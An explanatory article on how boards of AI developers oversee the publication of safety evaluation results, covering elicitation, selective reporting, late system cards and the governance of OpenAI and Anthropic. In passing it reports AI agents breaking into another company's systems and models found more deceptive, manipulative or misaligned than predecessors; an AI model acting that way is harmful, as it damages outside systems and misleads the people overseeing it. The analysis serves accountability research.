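# Board oversight of safety evaluation disclosure at AI developers

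## How do safety test results reach the board and the public?

A company that builds an advanced AI model also tests it for dangerous abilities, decides from the results whether to release it, and publishes an account of what it found. The company's board of directors is legally responsible for supervising its managers. Board oversight of safety evaluation disclosure is the directors' supervision of the published account, in particular of whether it fairly describes tests that outsiders cannot see.

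### The tests and the documents

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has dangerous abilities or behaves in harmful or unintended ways. Biological weapons are a standard subject. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on its most severe risks, describes tests that follow the stages of making such a weapon, from the first idea to release. Domain experts develop the tests, some of which cover how to troubleshoot the laboratory work. Developers use the scores to help judge whether a model has reached a threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which their own policies call for stronger safeguards. A model crosses OpenAI's "High" threshold in this field if it gives a novice meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered.

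Testers find only the capabilities they manage to draw out of the model through prompts, tools or training, a process called elicitation. OpenAI's policy calls for testing with the most capable settings, the best available supporting software, and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Even then, OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use.

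The public learns about safety test results mainly from a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its evaluations and safeguards. OpenAI has committed to publishing the scope of the testing, the capability evaluations in each category of risk it tracks, and its reasons for deploying the model. For a model above the High threshold, it adds information about safeguards. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) says its cards also include the results of external red teaming, in which outsiders try to provoke harmful behaviour. Some releases get only a supplement to an existing card. On OpenAI's *Safety* news page, the October 2026 entry for GPT-6.1 Terra is an addendum to the system card for GPT-6 Astra.

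A risk report is broader than a system card: it is a developer's written assessment of the risks its models pose and how well its safeguards work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made these reports part of its safety policy in February 2026 and says they quantify risk across all its deployed models (Anthropic, 2026). They also give the company's reasons for continuing development and deployment, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. System cards and risk reports both draw on raw evaluation data, meaning the logs, transcripts and scores of every test run, before anyone selects or summarises them.

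### From the test run to the chief executive

Following one test result from the logs upwards shows where people choose what to report. The steps in this example come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and the numbers are hypothetical. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with Californian and European law, still referred to these steps in May 2026. They may change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the policy, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

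Suppose OpenAI tests a model on 100 questions about laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI decided in advance that 60 correct answers would be the "indicative threshold", the score at which the model may have reached High. The model gets 52 right on the first run. An engineer notices that it ran out of space on the longer answers, raises the length limit, and allows several attempts at each question. The model then gets 63 right, and both runs are in the logs.

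The person running the evaluation decides how hard to try to elicit the model's capabilities and when to stop. Schuett (2023) writes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that people who develop a model often evaluate it too, at least during training, and that their interest in shipping quickly may lead them, consciously or not, to play down worrying results. Even if nobody hides anything, an engineer has a reason to stop at a score of 52, because continuing to 63 would take time, make work for others and could delay a colleague's launch. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It considered the risk of a substantial underestimate low and said that an internal report had disclosed the gap.

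The evaluation team then turns the scores into what OpenAI calls a Capabilities Report, which contains the automated test results and "any noteworthy observations that should affect interpretation". The observations leave plenty of room for judgment. The team could present 63 as a score above the line, or it could add that a dozen of the questions resemble published material that the model may have memorised. That caveat might be correct, but management would also be glad to read it, and the analysts work for management. A spokesperson said in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) that OpenAI's research leads for cyber, biological and self-improvement risks all report to its head of safety. The spokesperson was responding to a Financial Times report that the company had dissolved its central evaluation team. An analyst who clears a dangerous model can lose a professional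 reputation, but promotion and staff usually come from people who want the launch.

The Capabilities Report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper research, such as trials with human experts. It does not rely on the score alone, but weighs all the available evidence, including how sound the test was. Such judgements have become harder. When Anthropic decided in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, it conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

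In the example, the group calls in biologists, who find the model's advice useful but unreliable, and concludes that the model is below High. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, and the same person can reappoint them, so a member who regularly opposes launches has some reason to worry about losing the seat. But OpenAI also records the group's decision and reasoning, which gives members some reason to be careful, since they would not want a careless decision on record after an accident.

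The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or the designate makes the final decision, may accept any remaining risk, and may decide without the group's participation. By this point, the figures 52 and 63 may have been reduced to the statement that expert review placed the model below the threshold.

No one on this path has more at stake than the chief executive. ETV Bharat put OpenAI's annual revenue at about $40 billion in August 2026 and its possible stock market value at up to $1 trillion. Releasing a flagship model late would put some of that in doubt, and so would releasing a harmful one. California sued the company in the autumn of 2026, alleging a culture that put growth and rapid development before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A delay hurts the company immediately, whereas a lawsuit comes later, if it comes. Similarly,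 Schuett argues that when developers promise to pause if safeguards fall short, the people involved have strong incentives to find the safeguards adequate, because a pause would be so expensive.

### What a board can and cannot see

A board sets a company's strategic priorities, oversees its risks and can replace its senior executives, but it does not run the business from day to day. Directors do not conduct safety evaluations and would not normally write a system card. They do much of their detailed work in committees, small groups of directors to which the board assigns a subject such as the accounts or executive pay. A safety committee is the committee that oversees safety, whatever the company calls it.

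An independent director is a board member who is not an executive and has no material tie to the company under the applicable rule. OpenAI's first safety committee, formed in May 2024, was not fully independent. CIO Dive reported that its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, so he helped review the work of the company he ran. That September, OpenAI announced that the committee would become independent, chaired by a Carnegie Mellon University professor.

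An independent director has less to lose from a missed launch date than the executive who promised it. But independent directors have seats and reputations to protect, and they too would be embarrassed if the company were found to have misled the public. This gives them a reason to ask hard questions before the company publishes its safety test results, though it may also give them a reason not to look into problems afterwards.

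The company's legal form also matters. Anthropic, for instance, is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. A director of such a company can more easily defend publishing an embarrassing result, even if it reduces sales, than a director who owes duties only to shareholders. However, this legal form does not help directors find out about such results in the first place.

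Directors depend on managers for safety test results. Schuett observes that non-executive directors work part-time and rely on executives, who may say what they think the board wants to hear. Economists call this a principal-agent problem because the board (the principal) is responsible for overseeing risk, while the executives (the agents) hold the information. Schuett cites November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information from them, but he advises caution about those reports.

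The safety committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions, require reports, and delay a release until the company has dealt with its concerns. The full board can reverse a decision of the chief executive. But according to OpenAI's 2024 description, the committee learns about evaluations largely from briefings by company leadership, supplemented by regular contact with the safety and security teams. The directors therefore rely mostly on the executives for the information they need to decide whether to overrule them. In the hypothetical case, the executives might truthfully tell the committee that the model is below High after expert review. A director would know to ask about the other score only if they suspected that there had been more than one run.

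Some information can reach the board or the public by other routes. OpenAI's employees can raise concerns about breaches of the policy. Schuett proposes an internal audit unit that would check the company's controls and report to the board, and that could tell directors how far to trust management's reports. External evaluators, which test a developer's models or check its controls from outside the company, are a third route. ITPro reported that OpenAI has agreed to give four of them access to internal material, including evaluation data and discussions with its researchers.

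### What reaches the public

The last choice is what to publish. OpenAI's policy allows it to redact or summarise published results where necessary, for example to protect intellectual property or safety. Some redactions are clearly justified, since a transcript of successful advice on weapons would help people who want to build them. But outsiders cannot easily tell a cut that protects safety from one that only makes the results look better. The system card for the hypothetical model might include both scores and the biologists' findings, only the conclusion, or only the score of 52. Every sentence in each version could be true, but publishing only the 52 would be a clear case of selective reporting, which means choosing which tests, runs or findings to report in a way that makes the result look better than the full record.

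OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the safety committee no specific role in approving a system card, but the committee could ask for a draft under its general power to require reports. Anthropic gives its directors a defined role in one situation. GovAI reports that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report if the company goes ahead partly because of a marginal risk assessment, an estimate of how much danger its model adds to what already exists. The Trust is a separate body that can elect some of the directors.

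Developers sometimes publish findings that count against them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that further evaluations had led the company to place its model Astra at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of its two levels. That finding required stronger safeguards, but it also had a commercial upside, because it showed potential customers that the model was extremely good at finding security flaws. Developers are probably more tempted to understate results with no such upside, such as a safeguard that fails or a model that deceives its users.

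### The causal question

Do independent directors charged with safety oversight bring a developer's published account closer to the full record? An account is closer if someone who reads the system card or risk report would reach conclusions nearer to those of someone who had read everything. Length is a poor guide to this, because removing a laboratory recipe may not change a reader's conclusions, whereas removing the 63 would.

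It is hard to establish that independent directors make a company's safety reports more candid, because nobody can observe the same company releasing the same model after the same tests under a different board. Comparing companies is a weak substitute, since a company that recruits independent directors may have been more candid to begin with. Comparing one company's reports over time is also difficult, because other things change. OpenAI made its agreements with the four external evaluators after its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and it linked the agreements to commitments under an accord with the White House. If its reports become more candid as a result, political pressure is at least as likely an explanation as the directors' influence.

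Directors might also influence disclosure in ways that are hard to detect. When a committee sends back a draft, there is evidence of its influence, at least inside the company. But there is no such evidence if a manager includes the 63 from the start because they expect awkward questions. A committee that rarely sends drafts back could therefore be effective or useless.

Whether directors make the model safer is a separate question from whether they make disclosure more accurate. A board could delay a dangerous release and still let a flattering system card go out with it, or insist on a frank account of a dangerous model that the company then sells. Testing affects both safety and disclosure. If the engineer in the example had stopped after the first attempt, a system card reporting 52 would have matched the record exactly but misled readers about what the model could do. Directors who pressed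 for better elicitation would improve the record itself, and comparing the record with the published account does not measure that improvement.

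## How can a safety report flatter a model, and how often does it happen?

Between planning a test and publishing a system card, a developer makes many choices that can make its model look less dangerous or better controlled than the full record would show. Developers can also have honest reasons for nearly all of these choices.

### Choices made during testing

The easiest way to avoid a worrying result is to leave out the test that might produce it. A developer studying biological risk can easily ask the model exam questions about viruses. A human uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others with ordinary sources only, is better evidence of what a real novice could do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine AI developers, reports that none ran such a trial on the flagship model under review. Anthropic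 had run uplift trials for Claude Opus 4.6, but for Opus 4.7 it relied on expert red teaming, long tasks and automated questions. That may be reasonable, because trials are slow and repeating one on a similar model may teach the developer little. To tell a reasonable omission from a convenient one, a reader would need a list of the tests planned before any results came in, with a reason for each test dropped. Google gave such a reason in its report on Gemini 3 Pro, where it said it left two of seven AI research tasks out of a benchmark because they required internet access.

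A developer can also run the right test with too little effort, like the engineer in the earlier example who could have stopped at 52. Weak elicitation is often innocent, since testers run out of time and nobody knows beforehand which prompt or tool will work best. Sometimes testers limit the effort out of caution, as when Meta ran sensitive biological tests on isolated computers without external tools and described the results as a lower bound. To judge the effort, a reader needs to know the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget, and how the testers dealt with refusals. Scores at several levels of effort are especially useful, because if the score is still rising at the largest budget, the testers have not found the limit of what the model can do.

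More computation does not always raise the score. The Future of Life Institute notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse on Google's cybersecurity tests in Deep Think mode, which lets the model use more computation, than without it. Google disclosed this result. A developer that tested only Deep Think, expecting it to be the strongest mode, would have unintentionally understated the danger.

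The choice of model version matters because developers often keep training a model while they test it. An early version may be less capable than the one customers get. A version that refuses dangerous requests may also score low on a test of dangerous knowledge, even though anyone who gets past the refusals can still obtain that knowledge. Developers have good reasons to change a model after testing, such as fixing a fault they found. Readers need to know which version each test used, whether its refusals were switched off, and what changed afterwards. The largest developers do fairly well on this point. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released the same versions they had used in their final safety evaluations, and Google described the changes it made to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last round.

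Finally, a developer may run the same test several times and report only some of the runs. Testers discard runs for good reasons, such as a server crash, a tool failing to load, or answers appearing in the prompt. But they are more likely to look for such faults when the result is unwelcome. To check for selective reporting, a reader would need the total number of runs, including discarded ones, and a discard rule that the developer wrote down in advance.

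### What choosing among runs does to a score

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 20% of the time, and the developer's threshold is 15%. The testers try six prompt set-ups (combinations of instructions and tools) and make 20 attempts with each. All six are equally effective, but the testers do not know that.

On average, each set-up produces four successes in 20 attempts (20%). Some produce more and others fewer by chance, and the lowest of the six scores averages about 9%. If a developer published only the lowest score, its model would seem comfortably under the threshold.

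A developer that is free to choose among the six set-ups will have at least one score below the 15% threshold about three times out of four. Each set-up has about a 21% chance of producing two successes or fewer, which puts its score under 15%. The chance that all six avoid this is 0.79⁶, or about 25%.

Pooling all 120 attempts gives a score of about 20%. Its standard error, the typical distance between such a score and the true rate, is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 120), or 3.7 percentage points. The pooled score would fall below 15% about one time in fifteen.

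Pooling gives the right answer here because the six set-ups are equally good. Suppose instead that one of them works 50% of the time and the other five work 14% of the time. The pooled rate is still 20%, but someone who wants to misuse the model will look for the prompt that works best and can then pass it on, so the relevant figure for this danger is 50%. Developers testing for a dangerous ability therefore need the strongest elicitation they can manage, because an average that includes weaker prompts can understate what a determined person could get out of the model.

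An attacker can also try again. At a success rate of 20% per attempt, ten independent attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. This helps most when success is easy to recognise, as with a program that breaks into a computer. It helps less with a laboratory procedure, where finding out which of ten answers is right could take weeks.

Reporting the highest of the six scores would also mislead readers, because luck tends to inflate it. In the original example, where every set-up has a true success rate of 20%, the highest score averages about 32%. It is better to use the first round to find the most promising set-up, test it again with fresh attempts, and publish the new score alongside the first-round results. If there is no time to retest, it is safer to act on the highest score, even though it tends to be too high.

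An average is the right measure for some other questions, such as how often a model deceives people in everyday use. To measure that, a developer should look at a representative sample of everyday conversations. A prompt designed to provoke deception shows that the behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

### Choices made in the report

After testing a model, the developer compares the scores with its thresholds. A threshold may be so vague that no result would clearly cross it, or the developer may move it after seeing the result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management, including practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They often used words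 such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments seemed to have weakened over time without a clear justification.

A developer may move a threshold because it has learned that the old one was in the wrong place, or keep one vague because nobody knows how to quantify the risk. Dated copies of the policy, with a reason for each change, would help readers judge these decisions. Reporting whether the new model would have crossed the old threshold would help even more.

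Developers also decide what counts as success. The Future of Life Institute compared how companies scored cybersecurity challenges in which a model has to break into a practice system. Anthropic reported the success rate for a single attempt on one set of challenges. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if any of twelve attempts worked, while Meta reported results for anything from one to thirty attempts. A model with a one-in-five chance of solving each challenge on each attempt would score 20% by Anthropic's measure and about 93% by OpenAI's. Both measures are legitimate, but a reader who does not know which one a company used could easily mistake a dangerous model for a safe one.

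Averages can hide bad cases even when the developer includes every run. A safeguard that blocks 98% of dangerous requests overall might block almost none of those in a language that makes up 2% of the test. A model could average 30% on ten tasks by always succeeding at three and always failing the other seven. If those three are the hardest steps in an attack, 30% is a misleading summary. Google concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro was below its alert threshold for AI research partly because the model's average across a set of research tasks was below that threshold. Developers have a sound statistical reason to use averages, since scores on single tasks are noisier. If they also published the score and number of attempts for each task, readers could check for bad cases.

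Readers may be unable to interpret a score if the developer leaves out its methods. For example, they need to know whether the test questions were in the model's training data. Memorised answers can make a model look more dangerous than it is, while training on the same requests that later test its safeguards can make it look safer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the thirteen companies it assessed adequately disclosed this overlap between training and test data.

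Developers have security reasons for withholding some test questions, and publishing them would also spoil the test for later models. But they could still publish the number and type of questions, say who wrote them and explain how the answers were scored, and let an external evaluator see the rest. In 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a volunteer-run project, offers developers a checklist with a completeness score, so they can see what is missing before they publish. Standards like these make omissions visible, but they may not reveal selective reporting. A developer could fill in every field accurately for the most flattering of six runs, unless one of the fields is the number of runs.

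A late report can flatter a model because the first customers and reviewers have to judge the model without it. By the time it appears, most of the attention may have moved on. The delay may have an innocent cause, such as unfinished analysis or a release that the developer regards as experimental. To assess the delay, readers need to know when the final tests ended, when people began using the model, and when the report came out. Internal use counts too, because staff can misuse a model and an unsafe model can do damage inside the company. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing finished only after "some period of broad internal use".

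The last choice is how to word the result. A developer can truthfully write that it found no evidence of a dangerous ability after a test that would probably have missed it, so the statement means little unless readers also know how thoroughly the developer tested. If a model fails all of 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level, which is only just under the threshold in the example above.

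Comparisons with earlier models can also be misleading. A report may describe a model as "broadly similar" to its predecessor when it scores two points worse. If this happens for five releases in a row, the score falls by ten points, although no single report contained a false comparison. Developers need to summarise, since a report with a caveat in every sentence would be hard to read. Publishing the scores for the new model and several earlier ones beside the summary would let readers see whether the wording is fair.

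Some developers do disclose when a new model compares badly with earlier ones on safety. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 was "slightly more misaligned" than its predecessors, meaning somewhat more prone to act against its developers' intentions, but said it had found no evidence of high-severity misalignment. Anthropic called the alignment risk from Opus 4.7 very low, but higher than for its models before Claude Mythos Preview.

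### How much information is missing?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index regularly checks whether AI developers publish specified information about their main models, and scores each company out of 100. Wan and colleagues reported that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The companies usually disclosed some evaluations of capabilities and risks, but were less open about how they had run them. They often gave too little detail for anyone else to repeat the evaluations, and only some let outsiders test the model before release.

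The fall of 17 points exaggerates how much more secretive the companies became. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own web page, the researchers changed the indicators for 2025, making several harder to satisfy, and added companies, some of which scored very low. Still, some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for instance, published the energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

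The total is also a poor measure of candour about danger, because only five of the 100 indicators fall under risks and most concern other subjects, such as training data, water use and customers. A company could gain many points by describing its data centres while publishing a one-sided account of its safety tests. The total also depends on effort, since companies that prepared their own transparency reports and discussed them at length with the researchers scored considerably higher. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers had to prepare the other six, including the one on Anthropic.

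The AI Safety Index is more useful here because it covers dangerous-capability tests directly. The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and gave the panel a comparison of what each company had published. The comparison covered tests in five areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, the automation of AI research, scheming and other misaligned behaviour, and manipulation of people. The table summarises it.

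| Developer and model | Areas with reported tests | Elicitation methods described? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | All five | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | All five | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Four; manipulation missing | Yes |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Four; manipulation missing | Yes |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Four; AI research missing | Only the use of versions without safeguards |
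| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None presented as a risk assessment | No |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | None | No |
| DeepSeek, V4 | None | No |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | None | No |

Four of the nine developers therefore published no dangerous-capability assessment that a reader could examine. The table does not measure quality, and a reported test may be a single benchmark score. The panel gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−, and failed the other four. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December, Anthropic and OpenAI had each received a B for risk assessment. Their overall scores hardly changed, from 2.67 to 2.66 for Anthropic and from 2.31 to 2.28 for OpenAI, on a scale where an A is worth 4. The drop from B to C+ calls for some caution, since reviewers choose their own weights for the indicators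 and the panel gained a member between the two editions.

Each of the nine companies could add to the public record by answering a survey, but only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai did. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and often cannot tell poor transparency from poor safety practice. This also limits what the reviews can show about selective reporting. If a company has published no test of manipulation, the table cannot show whether it never ran one, ran one and found nothing, or hid a bad result.

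A more open company can look worse than a secretive one. Critics could quote xAI's published results showing that Grok 4.1 was more deceptive and more manipulative than its predecessor, but Mistral published no comparable results. A disclosure index partly corrects for this by penalising companies that don't publish results, but customers and journalists may not.

### Late and missing system cards

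Missing documents are easier to prove, because anyone can compare a model's release date with the date of its card. In *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025), TechCrunch reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, Google's name for a system card. Google replied that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. It published a card about three weeks after the release.

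OpenAI gave a different defence when it launched GPT-4.1 that April. TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) that the company said the model was not at the frontier and so did not need its own card. xAI released Grok 4 without a card in July 2025 and did not publish one until August, though an adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

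OpenAI's argument has some merit. A full report on every minor update would take staff away from more dangerous models, and a model weaker than one already on sale may add little risk. But the developer itself decides what counts as minor or experimental, often before outsiders have any evidence to challenge that decision. Google's argument is weaker, since an experimental label does not protect anyone if large numbers of people can use the model. The three cases show that a company could release a prominent model first and explain its safety later, or not at all, but none shows that the company was hiding a bad result.

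Practice may have improved since then, at least at Google. The newsletter writer thezvi wrote in *AI #190* that Gemini 4 Argon arrived in autumn 2026 "along with a robust safety report", though he had not yet reviewed the report in detail.

### Evidence that developers pick their results

The clearest evidence of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by the quality of their answers rather than their safety. People compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large developers could privately test many unreleased versions and publish only the score they liked. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

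A developer that wants to look safe can pick the lowest of many noisy scores. This is the same statistical effect as in the worked example, except that there the developer picks the highest score to look capable. Singh and colleagues submitted identical copies of one model under different names and got different scores, so part of the advantage of choosing among scores came from luck.

LMArena, the company that runs the leaderboard, disputed the analysis, saying that it had made its policy on pre-release testing public and that a developer is not treated unfairly just because a competitor chooses to submit more versions. This addresses the charge of favouritism better than the charge of selection, because a developer that tries 27 versions has more chances of a lucky score than one that tries a single version, even if both had the same opportunity. Several of the paper's authors also had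 an interest in the dispute, since they worked at Cohere, which competes with the developers they criticised.

Meta also chose a flattering version of Llama 4 for LMArena's ranking. The version that initially ranked high was tuned for conversation and differed from the one Meta released to the public. Meta had labelled the ranked version experimental, and responded that it tried out many custom variants. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

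This shows that a leading developer will choose among versions when the rules allow it and the reward is large, but not how often developers do the same with safety results. A top place on a public leaderboard brings customers immediately, while few customers compare scores on a virology test. But a bad score on a dangerous-capability test can delay a launch, so the temptation may be just as strong, and the public knows much less about these tests.

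Anthropic's 2024 admission of weak elicitation is the closest thing to direct evidence about safety tests, but it does not show that the company was trying to get a better result. Proving intent would require the raw evaluation data and probably the messages staff exchanged while deciding what to report.

No one outside the companies can measure how common selective safety reporting is. Researchers could look for it indirectly by collecting many published scores and checking whether suspiciously many fall just below a threshold, as accounting researchers look for companies whose profits fall just above zero. There are currently too few scores and numerical thresholds to do this.

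## What can the boards of the main AI developers do about safety evaluations?

Any board can in principle stop a product launch or demand to see every test run, because it can overrule or replace the chief executive. But part-time directors are more likely to use a power the company has written down and assigned to particular people, and managers will find such a power harder to resist. The main AI developers differ widely in how much of their boards' powers they have written down.

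The table compares the boards of five developers as of late 2026. The entries for Google, Meta and xAI rely on a December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues, which covered the companies' published safety frameworks but not their board charters. xAI has since become part of SpaceX. "Not checked" marks a point that a board charter or stock market filing might settle, while "undisclosed" means the company has not published the relevant document.

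| Developer | Who oversees safety? | Members | What do they receive? | Can they delay a release? | Do they have a say over what the company publishes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board | Zico Kolter (chair) and Paul Christiano; in 2024 also Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman | Briefings on evaluations for major releases, monitoring reports, and other reports on request | Yes | No stated power; the contract on the committee's approval right is undisclosed |
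| Anthropic | The full board, its safety and risk committee, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Committee: Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell | Board and Trust: risk reports that need their approval. Committee: not checked | Board and Trust: yes, where a risk report needs their approval. Committee: not checked | Board and Trust: over those risk reports. Committee: not checked |
| Google | No clear board role in its framework; unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review updates to it | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
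| Meta | No clear board role in its framework, which refers to a leadership team | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| xAI (SpaceX) | No clear board role in its framework | Not checked | No regular reports specified in its framework | Not checked | Not checked |

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's safety committee at first consisted mostly of insiders and could only make recommendations to the full board. Its nine members, announced in May 2024, were three outside directors, Altman, and five technical leaders, including the heads of preparedness and safety systems (OpenAI, 2024). They had 90 days to evaluate the company's safety processes. Altman and the technical leaders were reviewing their own work, but the technical leaders could find out what had happened in a test without a briefing.

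That September the board removed the insiders from the committee. Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Nakasone, a retired general; and Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI gave the committee the power to delay a release and promised it regular reports on monitoring after release. The committee would also approve a new framework with success criteria for launches. This could discourage flattering reports, because management would find it harder to change the criteria after a disappointing score if the directors had already approved them.

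A year later the committee's powers became part of an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They supervise charities, so they reviewed OpenAI's plan to reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation under the control of its nonprofit. Each agreed not to object after OpenAI made a series of commitments.

In its memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed to keep the committee inside the nonprofit and to give it, by contract, "an effective approval right" over the for-profit company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model is below the thresholds in OpenAI's policy, so the executives in the earlier example could not end the discussion by telling the committee that the model was below High.

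The for-profit company's charter must also require its directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when they deal with safety and security. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests against the mission, whereas directors of public benefit corporations ordinarily balance the two. If publishing a system card counts as a safety and security issue, the directors could not agree to leave out a bad score to protect sales.

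Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the for-profit company's. As chair of the committee, he may attend all meetings of the for-profit board and its committees, and he receives any safety information that its directors receive. This does not guarantee that he sees the full record, because executives could give the directors only a one-page summary.

A less prominent clause, which may be more useful, requires the for-profit company to give the nonprofit reasonable access to its research, models and employees, free of charge. If they disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could plausibly use this clause to have someone repeat an evaluation or go through the logs. But the committee might need the support of the nonprofit's full board, and almost all of those directors also sit on the for-profit board.

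The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same commitments. It adds that within a year the nonprofit must have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who are not on the for-profit board.

O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, reports Kolter's view that the agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee already had. Kolter described part of that authority as the ability to "request delays", which sounds weaker than the power to require them, though the difference may only be in tone. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers critical of the restructuring, cites his later testimony that the committee had formally requested two delays and met no pushback.

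The agreements made it harder for OpenAI to weaken the committee quietly. The memorandum requires the nonprofit to notify the California attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, but it does not require the attorney general's consent. A San Francisco court would resolve disputes over the memorandum.

OpenAI does not appear to have changed the committee's mandate in 2026. In September, Not For Private Gain knew of no announced change to the nonprofit's governance. That month, the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, described the committee as governing safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. This matches the committee's mandate in the 2025 agreements.

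The committee gained a member that month, when the foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning AI systems with human interests, and led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. He also advises the US government's centre for AI standards, where he has worked on evaluating advanced models. In his government role, he will now stay out of all model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI.

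Christiano attends the for-profit board as an observer without a vote, so he appears to be the second nonprofit-only director that OpenAI needed by late October. His appointment should make the committee better at questioning a briefing, though it does not add to the committee's formal powers. A director who has worked on safety evaluations is more likely to ask how many attempts the model had and whether anyone had switched off its refusals. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the world should judge AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results", a standard that a system card based on private data does not easily meet.

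OpenAI has not published the September 2024 resolution that defines the committee's authority or the contract that is supposed to contain the approval right, although it promised to send the California attorney general a copy of the contract. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff dedicated to supporting the committee, whose members all serve part-time.

OpenAI has also not said publicly which matters it counts as "safety and security", and whether the committee has any say over a system card may depend on that definition. Publishing the card is arguably one of the company's safety practices when it deploys a model, in which case the approval right covers it. OpenAI could reply that the right concerns the model itself and who may use it, and that management decides how to describe the tests.

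The commitments to the attorneys general do not settle this question, because they do not mention system cards. They require the for-profit company to publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission, but they give the committee no part in writing it. The committee also has no regular meeting with the California attorney general. The memorandum instead requires senior managers and the members of a different committee of the nonprofit to be available for such meetings.

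### Anthropic's board, Trust and committee

Under Anthropic's policy in 2025, the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to release a model, then shared their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Stelling and colleagues report that both bodies received capability reports on what the model could do and safeguards reports on the protections around it. The board approved changes to the policy, while the company only had to consult the Trust about them.

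Before each deployment, the Trust also received feedback from people inside and outside the company. Such feedback can help reveal selective reporting, since it may contain objections that the final report plays down. The public received only summaries of the evaluations, which the directors and trustees could have compared with the fuller reports, though Stelling and colleagues mention no duty to do so.

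The February 2026 rewrite gave both bodies their veto over risk reports that rely partly on a marginal risk assessment. Anthropic might make such an assessment if, for example, a competitor were already selling a model with the same dangerous ability. Extra approval makes sense here because almost any release can look harmless beside a careless competitor's. But the rule does not apply when Anthropic finds in its risk report that the danger is low in absolute terms, so managers who want to avoid a vote have a reason to reach that finding.

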